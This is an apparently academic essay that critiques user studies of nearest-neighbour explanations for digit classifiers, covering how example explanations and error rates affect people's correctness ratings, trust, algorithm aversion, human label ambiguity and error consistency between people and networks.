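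A simpler explanation is that people may judge a label more leniently when it comes with support, without drawing any conclusion about training data. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) describes a user study with a pattern much like the one in the digit experiments. Participants were fairly confident in the model's correct outputs however much explanation they received. When the model was wrong, their confidence tended to increase with the amount of explanation, and they became more willing to accept the wrong prediction. The paper links this to a finding in psychology that people become more confident in a hypothesis when someone gives them an explanation for it.

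This kind of leniency would have to depend on the examples seeming relevant. Extra material alone can't explain it, because the Dublin control group also saw three labelled digits. Nearest neighbours are almost certain to seem relevant, because they are chosen for their similarity to the item being classified.

All of these accounts assume that the participant reads the digit correctly and then rates the label generously. But when a digit is ambiguous, the examples may change which digit the participant thinks it is, and the higher rating would then be a sensible response to evidence.

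Photographs can be ambiguous too. In their 2023 study, Kenny and colleagues found that 7 of 24 misclassified images had mean correctness ratings above 2. One showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". The dataset counts the label as an error, but a participant could reasonably half agree with it because there are lemons in the picture. A digit has only one intended value, but its shape doesn't always make that value clear. If a few ambiguous digits account for most of the rise in ratings, the examples did little harm to people's judgement. Ambiguity can't be the explanation, though, if the rise is as large for digits that everyone can read. The published means don't show which is the case, because each participant's average covers all the misclassifications that person saw.

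Asking participants to type the number they see before they rate the label would help to tell these accounts apart. If people shown examples typed "0" for the query more often than the control group, the examples would have changed how they read the digit. If they typed "6" as often as the control group and still gave higher ratings, the cause would be leniency or a different understanding of "correct". The difference of 0.17 points is small enough to come from a minority of participants, and different participants may have had different reasons.

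### Do examples affect only errors?

According to the highlights of the 2021 article, explanations were only found to affect people's perception of errors. *Play MNIST For Me!* reports that a preliminary evaluation report from the DARPA programme on explainable AI contains a similar observation. The article's statement accurately describes which tests were significant, but the experiments don't provide enough support for it as a claim about how examples work.

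In the second experiment, the group shown examples rated correctness 0.20 points higher on misclassifications and 0.06 points higher on correct labels. One difference was significant and the other was not, but that doesn't establish that the examples affected the two types of label differently. To establish that, the researchers would have to test the 0.14-point gap between the two effects, which is called the interaction between examples and label type. They analysed correct and wrong labels as separate outcomes and report no such test.

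If a person's ratings of right and wrong labels are unrelated, a rough calculation from the published figures makes the 0.14 gap little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If people who rate right labels highly also tend to rate wrong ones highly, the comparison is more precise and the gap could be real. The published means are not enough to determine which is the case.

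A larger problem is that the five-point scale left little room for ratings of right labels to rise. Their mean was already 4.67 in the control group, a third of a point below the maximum. A rise as large as the one for misclassifications would have used up 60% of that space. Misclassifications, at 1.62, had more than three points of room. Ford and Keane's 2022 study shows how close ratings of familiar digits are to the top of the scale. Participants gave right MNIST labels 1,140 ratings of 4 or 5 and only 4 ratings of 1 or 2.

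Under these conditions, a general tendency to rate labels more generously would look like an effect on errors alone. Right labels were also rated slightly higher with examples. Their mean rating was 0.33 below a perfect 5 without examples and 0.27 below with them. That gap is nearly a fifth smaller, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. The lack of a clear effect on right labels is therefore not evidence against leniency or for the researchers' account.

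In 2025 Ford and Keane showed 98 people numerals in a script they did not know and compared two ways of choosing the examples. These digits were harder than those in the MNIST experiments, and the ratings of right labels were about twice as far below the top of the scale. Even so, those ratings averaged 4.33 in one group and 4.35 in the other, while the choice of examples changed the ratings of misclassifications. This time the researchers tested the interaction between the choice of examples and whether the label was right, and it was significant. This is better evidence that the examples affect ratings of errors more than ratings of right labels. But both groups saw examples, so the study did not test whether having any examples at all raises the ratings of right labels.

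The MNIST results are more informative about whether examples lower ratings of right labels. Ratings of plainly right labels could have fallen by more than three and a half points, but they did not fall when people saw examples. A drop was plausible, because in the experiment by Yang and colleagues the group with examples and maps correctly predicted fewer of the network's right answers (79% against 85%). People in that group had become readier to suspect mistakes in general, even where there were none. The experiment differed from the digit experiments in its task, photographs and maps, but it shows that explanations can change judgements of right labels when the ratings have room to move.

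The bottom of the scale also limits what the experiments can show. If examples helped people spot misclassifications, the ratings of misclassifications would go down. In the third experiment, the control group's mean was already 1.24, so examples could have lowered it by at most 0.24 points. People who have read numerals since childhood find nearly all the errors without help, so there are far more right answers that examples could change to wrong ones than wrong answers they could correct.

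## How the share of errors changes ratings and trust

The number of errors people saw affected their ratings more than the examples did. *Play MNIST For Me!* reports that people trusted the classifier less, and rated it as less correct overall, when more than 4% of the classifications they saw were wrong. Examples did not restore trust at any error rate. In the second experiment, however, people who saw more errors rated each individual error as more correct.

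### Trust and overall correctness

Participants judged the program as a whole after the last digit. By then they had seen about 1, 9 or 18 errors among 30 labels in the second experiment, and 1, 3, 5 or 7 among 25 in the third. Trust in the program and ratings of its overall correctness fell mostly between the lowest error level and the rest. In the second experiment, for example, they fell less between 9 and 18 errors than between 1 and 9.

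The workshop paper reports that trust falls when the error rate is above 4%, while the 2021 article by Kenny and colleagues reports that it falls from 3% onwards. Both numbers are the lowest rates the researchers tested, each equal to a single error, and not measured thresholds. The next rate was 12%, or three errors, so the fall begins somewhere between one error and three.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of the share of errors from that of their number, because the two tasks were almost the same length. A group that saw three errors among 75 labels would see the same 4% error rate as people who saw one error in 25, but as many errors as people who saw three in 25. If its trust matched that of the people who saw one error, the share would matter, whereas a match with those who saw three would mean that people count errors.

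The experiments had no error-free group for comparison, so they don't show how the first error affects ratings and trust. People may dismiss one error as a slip and change their minds only when they see a second or third. Or the first error may already lower ratings and trust considerably.

The timing of a lone error could matter too. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a 2006 dissertation, found that recent errors were associated with lower trust and lower estimates of an aid's reliability. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) lists the order of errors among the influences on overreliance. A participant who saw the only misclassification on the 29th of 30 digits would have it fresh in mind when answering the trust questionnaire, whereas one who saw it on the second digit would have seen 28 correct labels since.

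It was reasonable for participants who saw more errors to rate the program as less correct overall and to trust it less. Someone who has just watched a program get 18 of 30 digits wrong should rate it as less correct than someone who has watched it get 1 wrong. But the network's real error rate was about 1%, so even participants who saw a 12% error rate saw errors about twelve times as often as they normally occur. Their ratings show how seeing a poor classifier affects trust, but are little guide to how much people would trust this network in ordinary use.

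### Why people who saw more errors rated each one as more correct

The table gives the ratings of misclassifications in the second experiment. The last column is calculated by assuming that correct labels got the same average rating, 4.70, at every error rate.

| Shown error rate | Errors among 30 labels | Mean correctness rating of an error | Mean rating of all 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 1.23 | 4.58 |
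| 30% | 9 | 1.93 | 3.87 |
| 60% | 18 | 1.99 | 3.07 |

The rise from 1.23 to 1.93 is more than three times the 0.20-point difference that examples made in the same experiment. People may have become habituated, reacting less strongly to each new error. For example, someone might be startled the first time the network labels a 6 as a 0 and rate that classification 1, but rate the seventh mistake 2 because they are used to errors by then.

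Shifting standards could produce the same rise. A person who sees one error among 29 right labels can compare it only with labels that are plainly right, so it looks completely wrong. When there are nine errors, the person can also compare them with one another, and would naturally give the milder ones a 2 or a 3 on a five-point scale.

Both explanations assume that the groups saw equally bad errors, which may not be true. At the 3% level, each participant rated only one misclassification, so the group's mean depends heavily on which image the researchers chose. If all of the roughly 55 people in that group saw the same digit, their mean of 1.23 reflects that digit as much as the error rate. The workshop paper does not say whether the researchers varied the image between participants.

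A few ambiguous digits would be enough to produce the difference, even if no participant changed their standards or got used to seeing errors. Suppose that six of the nine errors at the 30% level were as obvious as the single error at 3% and also averaged 1.23. If the other three averaged 3.33, close to the middle of the scale, the mean for all nine would be 1.93. This account also fits the small rise from 1.93 to 1.99, because doubling the number of images from the same source should leave the average roughly unchanged. Habituation would fit that rise only if it were nearly complete by the ninth error.

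The third experiment is the best evidence on whether seeing several errors raises the ratings people give them. A quarter of its participants saw one misclassification, and the rest saw three, five or seven. Averaged across the groups with and without examples, participants rated misclassifications at 1.32. If seeing several errors had raised ratings to 1.93, as it seemed to in the second experiment, the mean would have been at least 1.70, even if everyone who saw one error had rated it 1. If ratings of single errors again averaged 1.23, those from the other three groups would have averaged only about 1.35.

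The large jump did not recur in the third experiment, although its highest error rate, 28%, was close to the 30% at which the jump had appeared. Habituation could explain both results only if it began abruptly between the seventh and ninth errors, so a difference in the images is a simpler explanation. The error rate itself could still have a small effect, perhaps a tenth of a point, but the 0.70 from the second experiment is not a good estimate of it.

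The second experiment excluded four people for inattention, which may also have contributed to the jump. At the 3% level, each person rated only one misclassification, so a single careless or generous 5 would be their entire score for misclassifications. At 60%, it would be one of eighteen ratings. If all four had been in the 3% group and had rated their only error 5, including them would raise that group's mean from 1.23 to about 1.49. Even in this extreme case, most of the jump would remain unexplained.

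An experimenter could settle this by showing every group the same misclassification at the same position in the sequence. If people rated it alike whether they saw 1 error or 18, the choice of images would explain the jump. Showing that error first to some people and last to others would test for habituation, which can't affect the first error anyone sees. An easier improvement would be to draw the single error for each person in the 3% group at random from all 18, so that the group's mean rating covered the same images as the 60% group's.

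The single-image problem matters less when comparing people with and without examples, provided both groups saw the same digits. But it limits how far that comparison generalises, because a third of the participants in the second experiment and a quarter in the third rated only one error, shown with one set of neighbours.

### Why examples changed ratings of errors but not trust

Examples made errors seem slightly less wrong, but people who saw the examples trusted the program no more than people who did not. These results are compatible because a change in how people rate one error need not carry over in full to their trust in the program.

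Part of the reason is that a rise of 0.20 on each error has little effect on the average rating of all 30 labels, if people judge the program by something like that average. It raises the average by less than 0.01 when there is one error and by 0.12 when there are 18. Over the same range of error rates, the average in the table falls by 1.5 points. Even if the examples worked equally well on every error, they would offset only a small fraction of that fall.

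An effect that small would also be hard to detect, because the second experiment had about 27 people in each combination of error rate and condition. If answers to a trust question have a standard deviation of one point, the means of two such groups must differ by more than half a point for the difference to be significant. Pooling the three error rates lowers this threshold to about 0.3 points. The experiments therefore rule out a large recovery of trust but could have missed a slight one.

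The two ratings also depend on different evidence. The neighbours show why the program might have labelled this 6 as a 0, which helps participants judge how bad the mistake was. Trust depends more on how they expect the program to classify the next digit. A participant who learns that some training zeros look like sixes has reason to judge this error less harshly, but also to expect more errors like it.

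Explaining an error can do little to improve ratings on several statements in the trust questionnaire. One is that the respondent can count on the tool to be right every time, and a single misclassification is enough to reject it, however good the explanation. Another is that the tool works well. Examples seem more likely to help with the statement that the outputs are predictable, since someone who has seen the odd zeros might learn which sixes the network will misclassify. But they would have to notice a pattern across several errors, and people at the lowest error level saw only one.

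The satisfaction questionnaire showed little difference between the groups, probably largely because of its wording. It asks about an explanation, but the control group was given unrelated digits instead of one. Those participants could mark every statement low or rate the unrelated digits as if they were the explanation. If many rated the digits, the questionnaire compared two similar-looking sets of pictures.

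Participants also rated statements that the explanation told them how to use the tool and was useful to their goals, but they had no use for the tool and no goal beyond finishing the task. Another statement was that the explanation showed how accurate the tool was. Anyone who can read digits can learn that from the labels, with or without neighbours.

Participants completed the questionnaire at the end, so their answers covered all the explanations together. At the 3% level, 29 of the 30 sets of neighbours accompanied a right label that nobody needed explained. Those 29 would dilute any satisfaction with the one informative set, which accompanied the error. Asking for a satisfaction rating straight after a misclassification would be a fairer test of what the examples contribute when the network is wrong.

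### Algorithm aversion

The fall in trust resembles a better-known result from forecasting research. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm they have seen make mistakes, even when the human's mistakes are larger.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used details of real applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw the true results alongside the model's forecasts, their own forecasts or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten further cases. Choosing the model would have earned them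 $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

People who had seen the model perform chose it less often. The largest of the five studies repeated the test with 1,036 people, who ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half the participants'. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of this study's data, confirms the published result and gives the number of people who made each choice. The table shows those counts as percentages, alongside the confidence ratings (on a scale from 1 to 5) that Dietvorst and colleagues report.

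| What people saw before choosing | People | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

With the groups combined, seeing the model's mistakes reduced the share of people who chose it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not make people less willing to rely on their own forecasts. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

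In the airline study, people who had seen the model perform still had more confidence in it than in themselves, yet most bet on themselves. A confidence rating can therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour. The digit experiments collected only ratings, so they don't show whether participants who reported less trust would have stopped using the classifier.

The digit experiments also do not demonstrate algorithm aversion. To do that, an experimenter has to offer people an alternative that is worse than the algorithm and see whether they choose it. At the error rates shown, an adult usually reads MNIST digits better than the program, so someone who sees it misread 7 digits in 25 and decides to rely on their own eyes is not making a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues also compared people who had seen the algorithm err with people who had not. The digit experiments cannot make this comparison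 because every participant saw at least one error.

A 2020 systematic review, summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), names five causes of algorithm aversion, including false expectations and a lack of perceived control. Errors may do so much damage because people expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and doubt that it can learn from a mistake. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies on that doubt and describe it as often faulty. Participants in the digit task knew that the program had "learned" to classify numbers, but they saw no sign of it learning from its errors during the task. They also had no control over its labels. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

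*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work in which people lost trust in algorithms after errors, regardless of the errors' severity or context. That would help explain the digit results. If mild errors reduce trust as much as gross ones, making errors look milder won't restore it. Its literature review also says that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the subject, and nearly every adult is an expert at reading digits.

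*Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, a more recent paper, analyses 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and finds the opposite asymmetry to the 2015 studies. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves, but the decrease was smaller than the increase. In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, people favoured themselves when they made one choice, as in the 2015 studies, and favoured the algorithm when they chose repeatedly, which reconciles the two results. The participants who judged digit classifications saw many outputs but never had to choose whether to use one, so neither result applies directly to them.

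The term "algorithm aversion" now covers different kinds of behaviour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any rejection of correct advice from an AI decision aid, and reports rates of 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at the United States Military Academy. The analysis included only easier rounds, in which people could check the right answer by eye. The task slightly resembles the digit task in that respect, but participants were deciding whether to follow advice, so their rejection rate does not measure how much trust people lose after seeing an error. The title of *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion, emphasises how much depends on the setting.

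### When an explanation does restore trust

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) found that explaining an automated aid's errors can restore trust in it. In a series of experiments, students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. With that explanation, they trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

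The two kinds of explanation differ in scope, which could account for the different results. Dzindolet and colleagues gave a reason that applied to the aid in general, which was directly relevant to the judgement they measured. Nearest neighbours explain the classification of one digit at a time. To find a general reason, a participant has to notice that the neighbours of several errors look odd and conclude that the training data contains misleading examples. Few people may do this when they have only been asked to rate labels.

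The students also had more reason to want the aid. Camouflaged soldiers are hard to find, so an aid that sometimes errs may still detect ones that a person misses, and knowing its weakness could make it seem worth keeping. Adults can easily read plain digits themselves, so a program that misreads them doesn't offer this benefit.

Adding one sentence to the digit task would test the first of these differences. One group would see only the neighbours, as before, and another would also read that the program tends to misclassify digits that resemble oddly written training examples. If trust rose only in the second group, the neighbours alone would have failed to raise it because people did not draw that general lesson from them. The experimenter would also need to vary the program's actual reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues found that trust rose even where it was unwarranted, so a higher trust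 score alone would not mean that the explanation had helped.

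## What reasonableness ratings measure

In the MNIST experiments, showing people nearest neighbours changed their reasonableness ratings in only a few cases. This is almost the reverse of the expected result, since neighbours should raise the reasonableness ratings of misclassifications more than their correctness ratings.

In the first experiment, examples raised reasonableness ratings for only one type of error, which *Play MNIST For Me!* does not name. In the second, examples affected ratings only for correct labels in the group that saw 60% errors, where the mean rating was 4.78 with examples and 4.38 with unrelated digits. In the third, examples had no effect on ratings of individual labels. Participants rated the program as a whole as less reasonable when they had seen more errors.

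The difference in the 60% group may be due to chance. The experiment allowed six comparisons of this kind, for right and wrong labels at three error rates. If examples had no effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would still be about one in four (own arithmetic, treating the comparisons as independent and uncorrected). The difference could also be real. Someone who has watched a program misread 18 of 30 digits may suspect that its right answers are luck, and neighbours that resemble the query are some evidence against that. The third experiment could not test the result, because its highest error rate was 28%.

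The researchers suspected that participants understood "reasonable" in different ways, which is plausible. If one participant in four took the word to mean that the label follows from the training data, and neighbours raised only those participants' ratings, by one point, the group mean would rise by 0.25. With 165 participants in two equal groups and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, only a difference above about 0.37 would be significant, so the experiment would probably miss the effect. The explanation is still a guess, though the researchers could easily have tested it by asking participants at the end what they had taken the word to mean. In their 2022 study, Ford and Keane asked about correctness and helpfulness instead of reasonableness.

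### Four standards for one error

The 6 that the network labelled 0 is reasonable by some standards and not by others.

| What "reasonable" might mean | Is the label 0 reasonable? | How to measure it without a rating |
|---|---|---|
| A person could make the same mistake | No, almost anyone reads a 6 | Compare people's errors with the network's |
| The image is ambiguous | No, the digit is plain | Ask many people to label it |
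| The label follows from the training data | Yes, if some training zeros look like this 6 | Remove those zeros, retrain and see whether the label changes |
| The mistake does little harm | It depends on the use | Put a cost on each confusion |

People can misread a clear image at a glance, so a mistake that a person could make does not require an ambiguous image. Ambiguity also does not justify every label, since a scrawl halfway between a 5 and a 6 is no reason to answer 0. The harm from a mistake depends on how the digit is used. Misreading a 6 as a 0 makes a bill wrong by six units if it is the last digit of a meter reading, but by 6,000 if it is the first of four. Participants saw single digits with no stated use, so anyone who judged by harm had to imagine one.

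Nearest neighbours are direct evidence only of whether a label follows from the training data. By that standard, a program that faithfully follows misleading data is equally reasonable whether it misreads one digit or seven, yet participants rated the program as less reasonable when it made more errors. These ratings suggest that, when judging the whole program, many participants may have taken "reasonable" to mean little more than "works well".

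A check that needs less computation than retraining would be to count how many of the 50 training images whose unweighted features are closest to the query's have the label 0. COLE-HP's neighbours would not work for this check, because they nearly always have the predicted label.

### What many people call the same image

Researchers can measure an image's ambiguity by asking many people to label it and recording how their labels spread. The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) presented in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They recruited 2,571 people online to sort 200 images each from the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set into its ten categories. After excluding 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. They chose these photographs partly because they are tiny (32 by 32 pixels),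 as people make so few errors on sharp pictures that a small number of labels would not be informative.

The spread in people's labels contains information about the images. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the full set of human labels for each image instead of a single right answer. Mean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on photographs from only loosely related categories. The networks became much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones.

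A common summary of the spread is its normalised entropy,

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the share of people who choose label i. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when every label gets an equal share. Entropy describes the image, however, and not the network's answer. If 25 of 50 people read a digit as a 6 and 25 read it as a 5, H is 0.30. If 40 read it as a 6 and 10 as a 0, H is only 0.22, yet the label 0 has far more support in this case. To judge a particular misclassification, the better number is the share of people who give the image the network's label.

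Collecting that number for the digit studies would cost about $7 at the rate Peterson and colleagues paid, since 50 labels for each of the 18 misclassifications in the 60% group come to 900 labels. If none of the 50 people read the 6 as a 0, the true share who would is probably below 6%. The experimenter could then check whether examples raise ratings only for digits that some people misread anyway.

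A network's uncertainty cannot replace asking people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their outputs with the human labels in CIFAR-10H. They did the same with FER+, a set of face photographs that up to ten people had sorted by emotion. Across the two datasets, the rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that networks and people ranked the images in the same order of uncertainty.

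They also report that all eight networks agreed on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, while all the human annotators agreed on only 35.7%. This exaggerates the gap, because eight voters are more likely to be unanimous than 51. If every image were clear and each voter, human or machine, had an independent 2% chance of making a mistake, eight voters would all agree on 85% of images and 51 voters on 36% (own arithmetic), which is close to the reported figures. The comparison on faces is fairer because it sets eight networks against at most ten people, and the networks were still unanimous about twice as often (56.3% against 28.0%). Singh and Pakrashi tested small, standard networks, so their figures may not hold for the largest current models.

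Networks are poor at indicating which images people find ambiguous, but their errors tend to fall on those images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the more accurate a CIFAR-10 classifier was, the more people disagreed about the images it got wrong. The errors of an MNIST network with 99% accuracy may therefore look more reasonable than those of a weak network, even without explanations.

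### Plausible mistakes under attack

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) measured how reasonable a network's mistakes were without showing people the network's answers. It used adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. The attack altered each image of a digit until the network gave it a chosen wrong label, called the target.

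Eleven people each saw 30 altered digits from MNIST or from photographs of house numbers. They typed the most and second most plausible labels they thought a reasonable classifier would give, or "N/A" if no label was plausible. Ross and Doshi-Velez counted a mistake as reasonable if the person had named the target label or found the image unrecognisable.

The attacks targeted three networks. The first had no defence. The second was trained with distillation, in which a network trains a second time on the probabilities it gave the first time. The third was trained with gradient regularization, which penalises a network if small changes to the pixels have a large effect on its output.

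| Network | MNIST: target most plausible | MNIST: mistake reasonable | House numbers: target most plausible | House numbers: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

Gradient regularization made the mistakes look more reasonable on both sets of digits. To fool the regularized network, the attack often had to make one digit look like another, while scattered specks, which volunteers described as "spurious noise", were enough to fool the other networks. But the study was a small pilot, and the differences between gradient regularization and no defence fell just short of significance, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The percentages are consistent with about 50 to 60 judgements in each cell (own arithmetic), and several of those came from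 the same person.

The definition of a reasonable mistake is also generous, because it counts an image that nobody can read the same as one that resembles the target. An attack that reduced every digit to grey fuzz would score 100% if people answered "N/A". Reporting "N/A" answers separately would fix this.

The procedure has a clear advantage over a rating of 1 to 5 because people commit to labels before they know the network's answer, so it cannot influence them. The results also show that, when no explanation is shown, the plausibility of mistakes can differ a good deal depending on how the network learned.

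### Errors that people and networks share

If "reasonable" means that a person could make the same mistake, the obvious test is to see whether people do. Error consistency measures how far two observers go wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Suppose a person and a network each misread 10 of 100 blurred digits. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 81 digits and both wrong on about 1, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they misread 5 of the same digits, both are wrong on 5 and right on 85, so the observed agreement is 90%. Error consistency is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they failed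 on exactly the same digits.

This doesn't show whether a person would call the 6 a 0, because they might mistake it for an 8 instead. Misclassification agreement addresses this by measuring how often two observers choose the same wrong label for images they both get wrong.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used both measures on photographs that earlier researchers had distorted, for example by blurring them or reducing the contrast. People and networks had sorted each photograph into one of 16 categories. Distortion helps because errors on clear images are too rare to compare, as they would be on plain MNIST digits. Four people took part in each of the 65 combinations of distortion and severity, and people did better than chance in 54 of them. In the most severe conditions, people performed at chance and no longer failed on the same images as one another.

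Xu and colleagues therefore compared each model's overlap with people to the overlap between one person and another, which is the most one could expect of a model. No model came close to this ceiling overall. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, were the most consistently similar to people. Under moderate distortion, several models came near the human level of misclassification agreement (giving the same wrong labels), but error consistency (failing on the same images) stayed below the human level.

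Networks and people also differ on tasks other than naming objects. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared the errors that models and people made on six chart-reading tests. On every test, every model's errors were much less similar to people's than the errors of two random halves of the human participants were to each other. GPT-4V, now long outdated, was the closest to people when the comparison included questions that some models had failed to answer in a valid form.

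A digit study could use the same method by showing each query image, blurred or very briefly, to a separate group who type what they see. If some of them type 0 for the 6, people also make the network's mistake under poor viewing conditions.

### Expert review of a network's mistakes

Some apparent mistakes are faults in the dataset. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) is named after an ImageNet photograph labelled "dough" that a model classified as "bagel". For the paper, experts reviewed the mistakes that leading classifiers still made on ImageNet and judged nearly half of each model's to be correct answers. They classed about 40% of the rest as major, meaning errors that most people would probably not make. Of every 100 recorded mistakes, about 50 were therefore correct answers, 20 were major errors and 30 were lesser errors (own arithmetic).

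When the reviewers call an error "major", they mean something closer to "a person wouldn't do this" than to "this does harm". An expert who sees a photograph without knowing the classifier's purpose can't judge harm any better than a participant who sees a single digit. Judging harm would require a list of costs from someone who uses the classifier, such as the cost of sending a letter to the wrong town.

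*When does dough become a bagel?* also offers ImageNet-M, a test set of 68 images on which several top models all made major mistakes, and proposes that future models should get nearly all of them right. Both the percentages and the test set reflect the classifiers of 2022, and newer models may fail on quite different images.

A short questionnaire can be enough for reviewing a model's mistakes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), raters sorted models' supposed mistakes into "clear mistake", "not a mistake" or "undecidable". Clear mistakes became less common as the models became more accurate. "Undecidable" is also easier to interpret than a 3 on an agreement scale.

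### A question with one meaning

Reasonableness ratings can show which errors people find easier to excuse. If the same participants rate one misclassification 4 and another 1, each person has probably applied much the same standard to both, so the ranking is informative even if standards differ between people. Comparing ratings between two groups is riskier, because the examples may also change what people take "reasonable" to mean. The groups' ratings of misclassifications did not differ in the second and third experiments, but this does not show that people failed to see where the errors came from.

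Naming the standard in the question would remove much of this uncertainty:

- For ambiguity, "Which digits could this be? Tick all that apply." The experimenter then checks whether the network's label is among them.
- For the training data, "Given the images the program learned from, how surprising is it that it answered 0?"
- For harm, "If this were the first digit of a postal code, how serious would the mistake be?"

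The training-data question is the one neighbours should help people answer, but a control group that sees unrelated digits has little to base an answer on. Asking people to predict classifications would be a fairer test. After seeing several misclassifications, everyone would see a new 6 written with a flourish, without a label or neighbours, and predict how the network will classify it. If people had learned from the earlier neighbours that some training zeros look like sixes, they would answer "0" more often than the control group for digits that the network misclassifies, but no more often for digits that it classifies correctly.

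## Judging classifications in an unfamiliar script

Adults spot most errors on MNIST digits without help, so examples can improve their judgement only a little. Ford and Keane (2022) repeated the rating task with numerals that the participants were unlikely to know. People missed more than half of the errors they gave a verdict on, although every item came with three nearest neighbours.

Each of the 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged 21 digits from MNIST and 21 from Kannada-MNIST, a matching dataset in the script of the Indian state of Karnataka. In each set, the network had labelled 12 digits correctly and 9 wrongly. Its error rate was therefore 43% on the digits shown, compared with about 4% on each dataset overall. Some participants started with MNIST and others with Kannada-MNIST, but the order made no difference.

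### Matching the two sets

Before each set, participants saw a centroid image of every class, roughly the average of its digits, with the class's written label. They also read in the instructions that people write these symbols in different ways, but had to work out for themselves how far a Kannada numeral could depart from its centroid image. Ford and Keane do not report whether the images stayed on the screen during the task.

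To make the sets comparable, Ford and Keane measured how close each query image and each neighbour was to the centroid of its own class. They used the Structural Similarity Index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. The two sets did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that they were equal. With 21 images in each set, the comparison would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three (own arithmetic).

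The matching also doesn't account for how close a digit is to other classes. A Kannada digit can be typical of its class and still resemble a different numeral. Ford and Keane show a symbol that looks very much like *mūru*, the Kannada 3, but belongs to another class. The Kannada errors may therefore have been harder to spot, even for people who grew up with the script.

Giving the same items to people who read both kinds of numeral would show why the English speakers did worse on the Kannada numerals. If these readers spotted errors equally well in both sets, the English speakers' difficulty would come from unfamiliarity with the script. If they also did worse on Kannada, the items themselves would be part of the cause.

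### Ratings, times and helpfulness

In the table, "identified" means that participants rated a right label 4 or 5, or a misclassification 1 or 2. The times cover everything participants did on the page for one item, including both ratings.

| | Mean correctness rating | Identified | Mean time | Mean helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, right labels | 4.80 | 99.7% | 11.5 s | 4.77 |
| MNIST, misclassifications | 2.15 | 77% | 15.4 s | 3.49 |
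| Kannada, right labels | 4.26 | 90% | 13.3 s | 4.37 |
| Kannada, misclassifications | 3.15 | 43% | 15.4 s | 3.71 |

The gap between the ratings of right and wrong labels shrank from 2.65 points on MNIST to 1.11 on Kannada. Most of the change came from the misclassifications, which participants rated a full point higher when they did not know the script.

Participants spent as long on Kannada errors as on MNIST errors, and about two seconds longer than on correct Kannada labels. These times don't fit well with Ford and Keane's statement that participants accepted the Kannada errors quickly, which they suggest may reflect trading accuracy for speed. Participants may have noticed something odd about the wrong labels without being confident enough to reject them. A test for a trade-off would need to check whether the same person was more accurate on the errors they looked at for longer.

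The four kinds of item ranked in the same order for helpfulness as for correctness. Participants rated the neighbours most helpful for right MNIST labels, where they needed help least. Ford and Keane attribute this to people calling an explanation helpful when the label is easy to accept. When the label was wrong, participants rated the neighbours more helpful for Kannada than for MNIST, although they caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. Neighbours that make a wrong label look right may seem helpful, so these ratings are a poor measure of whether the neighbours improved anyone's judgement.

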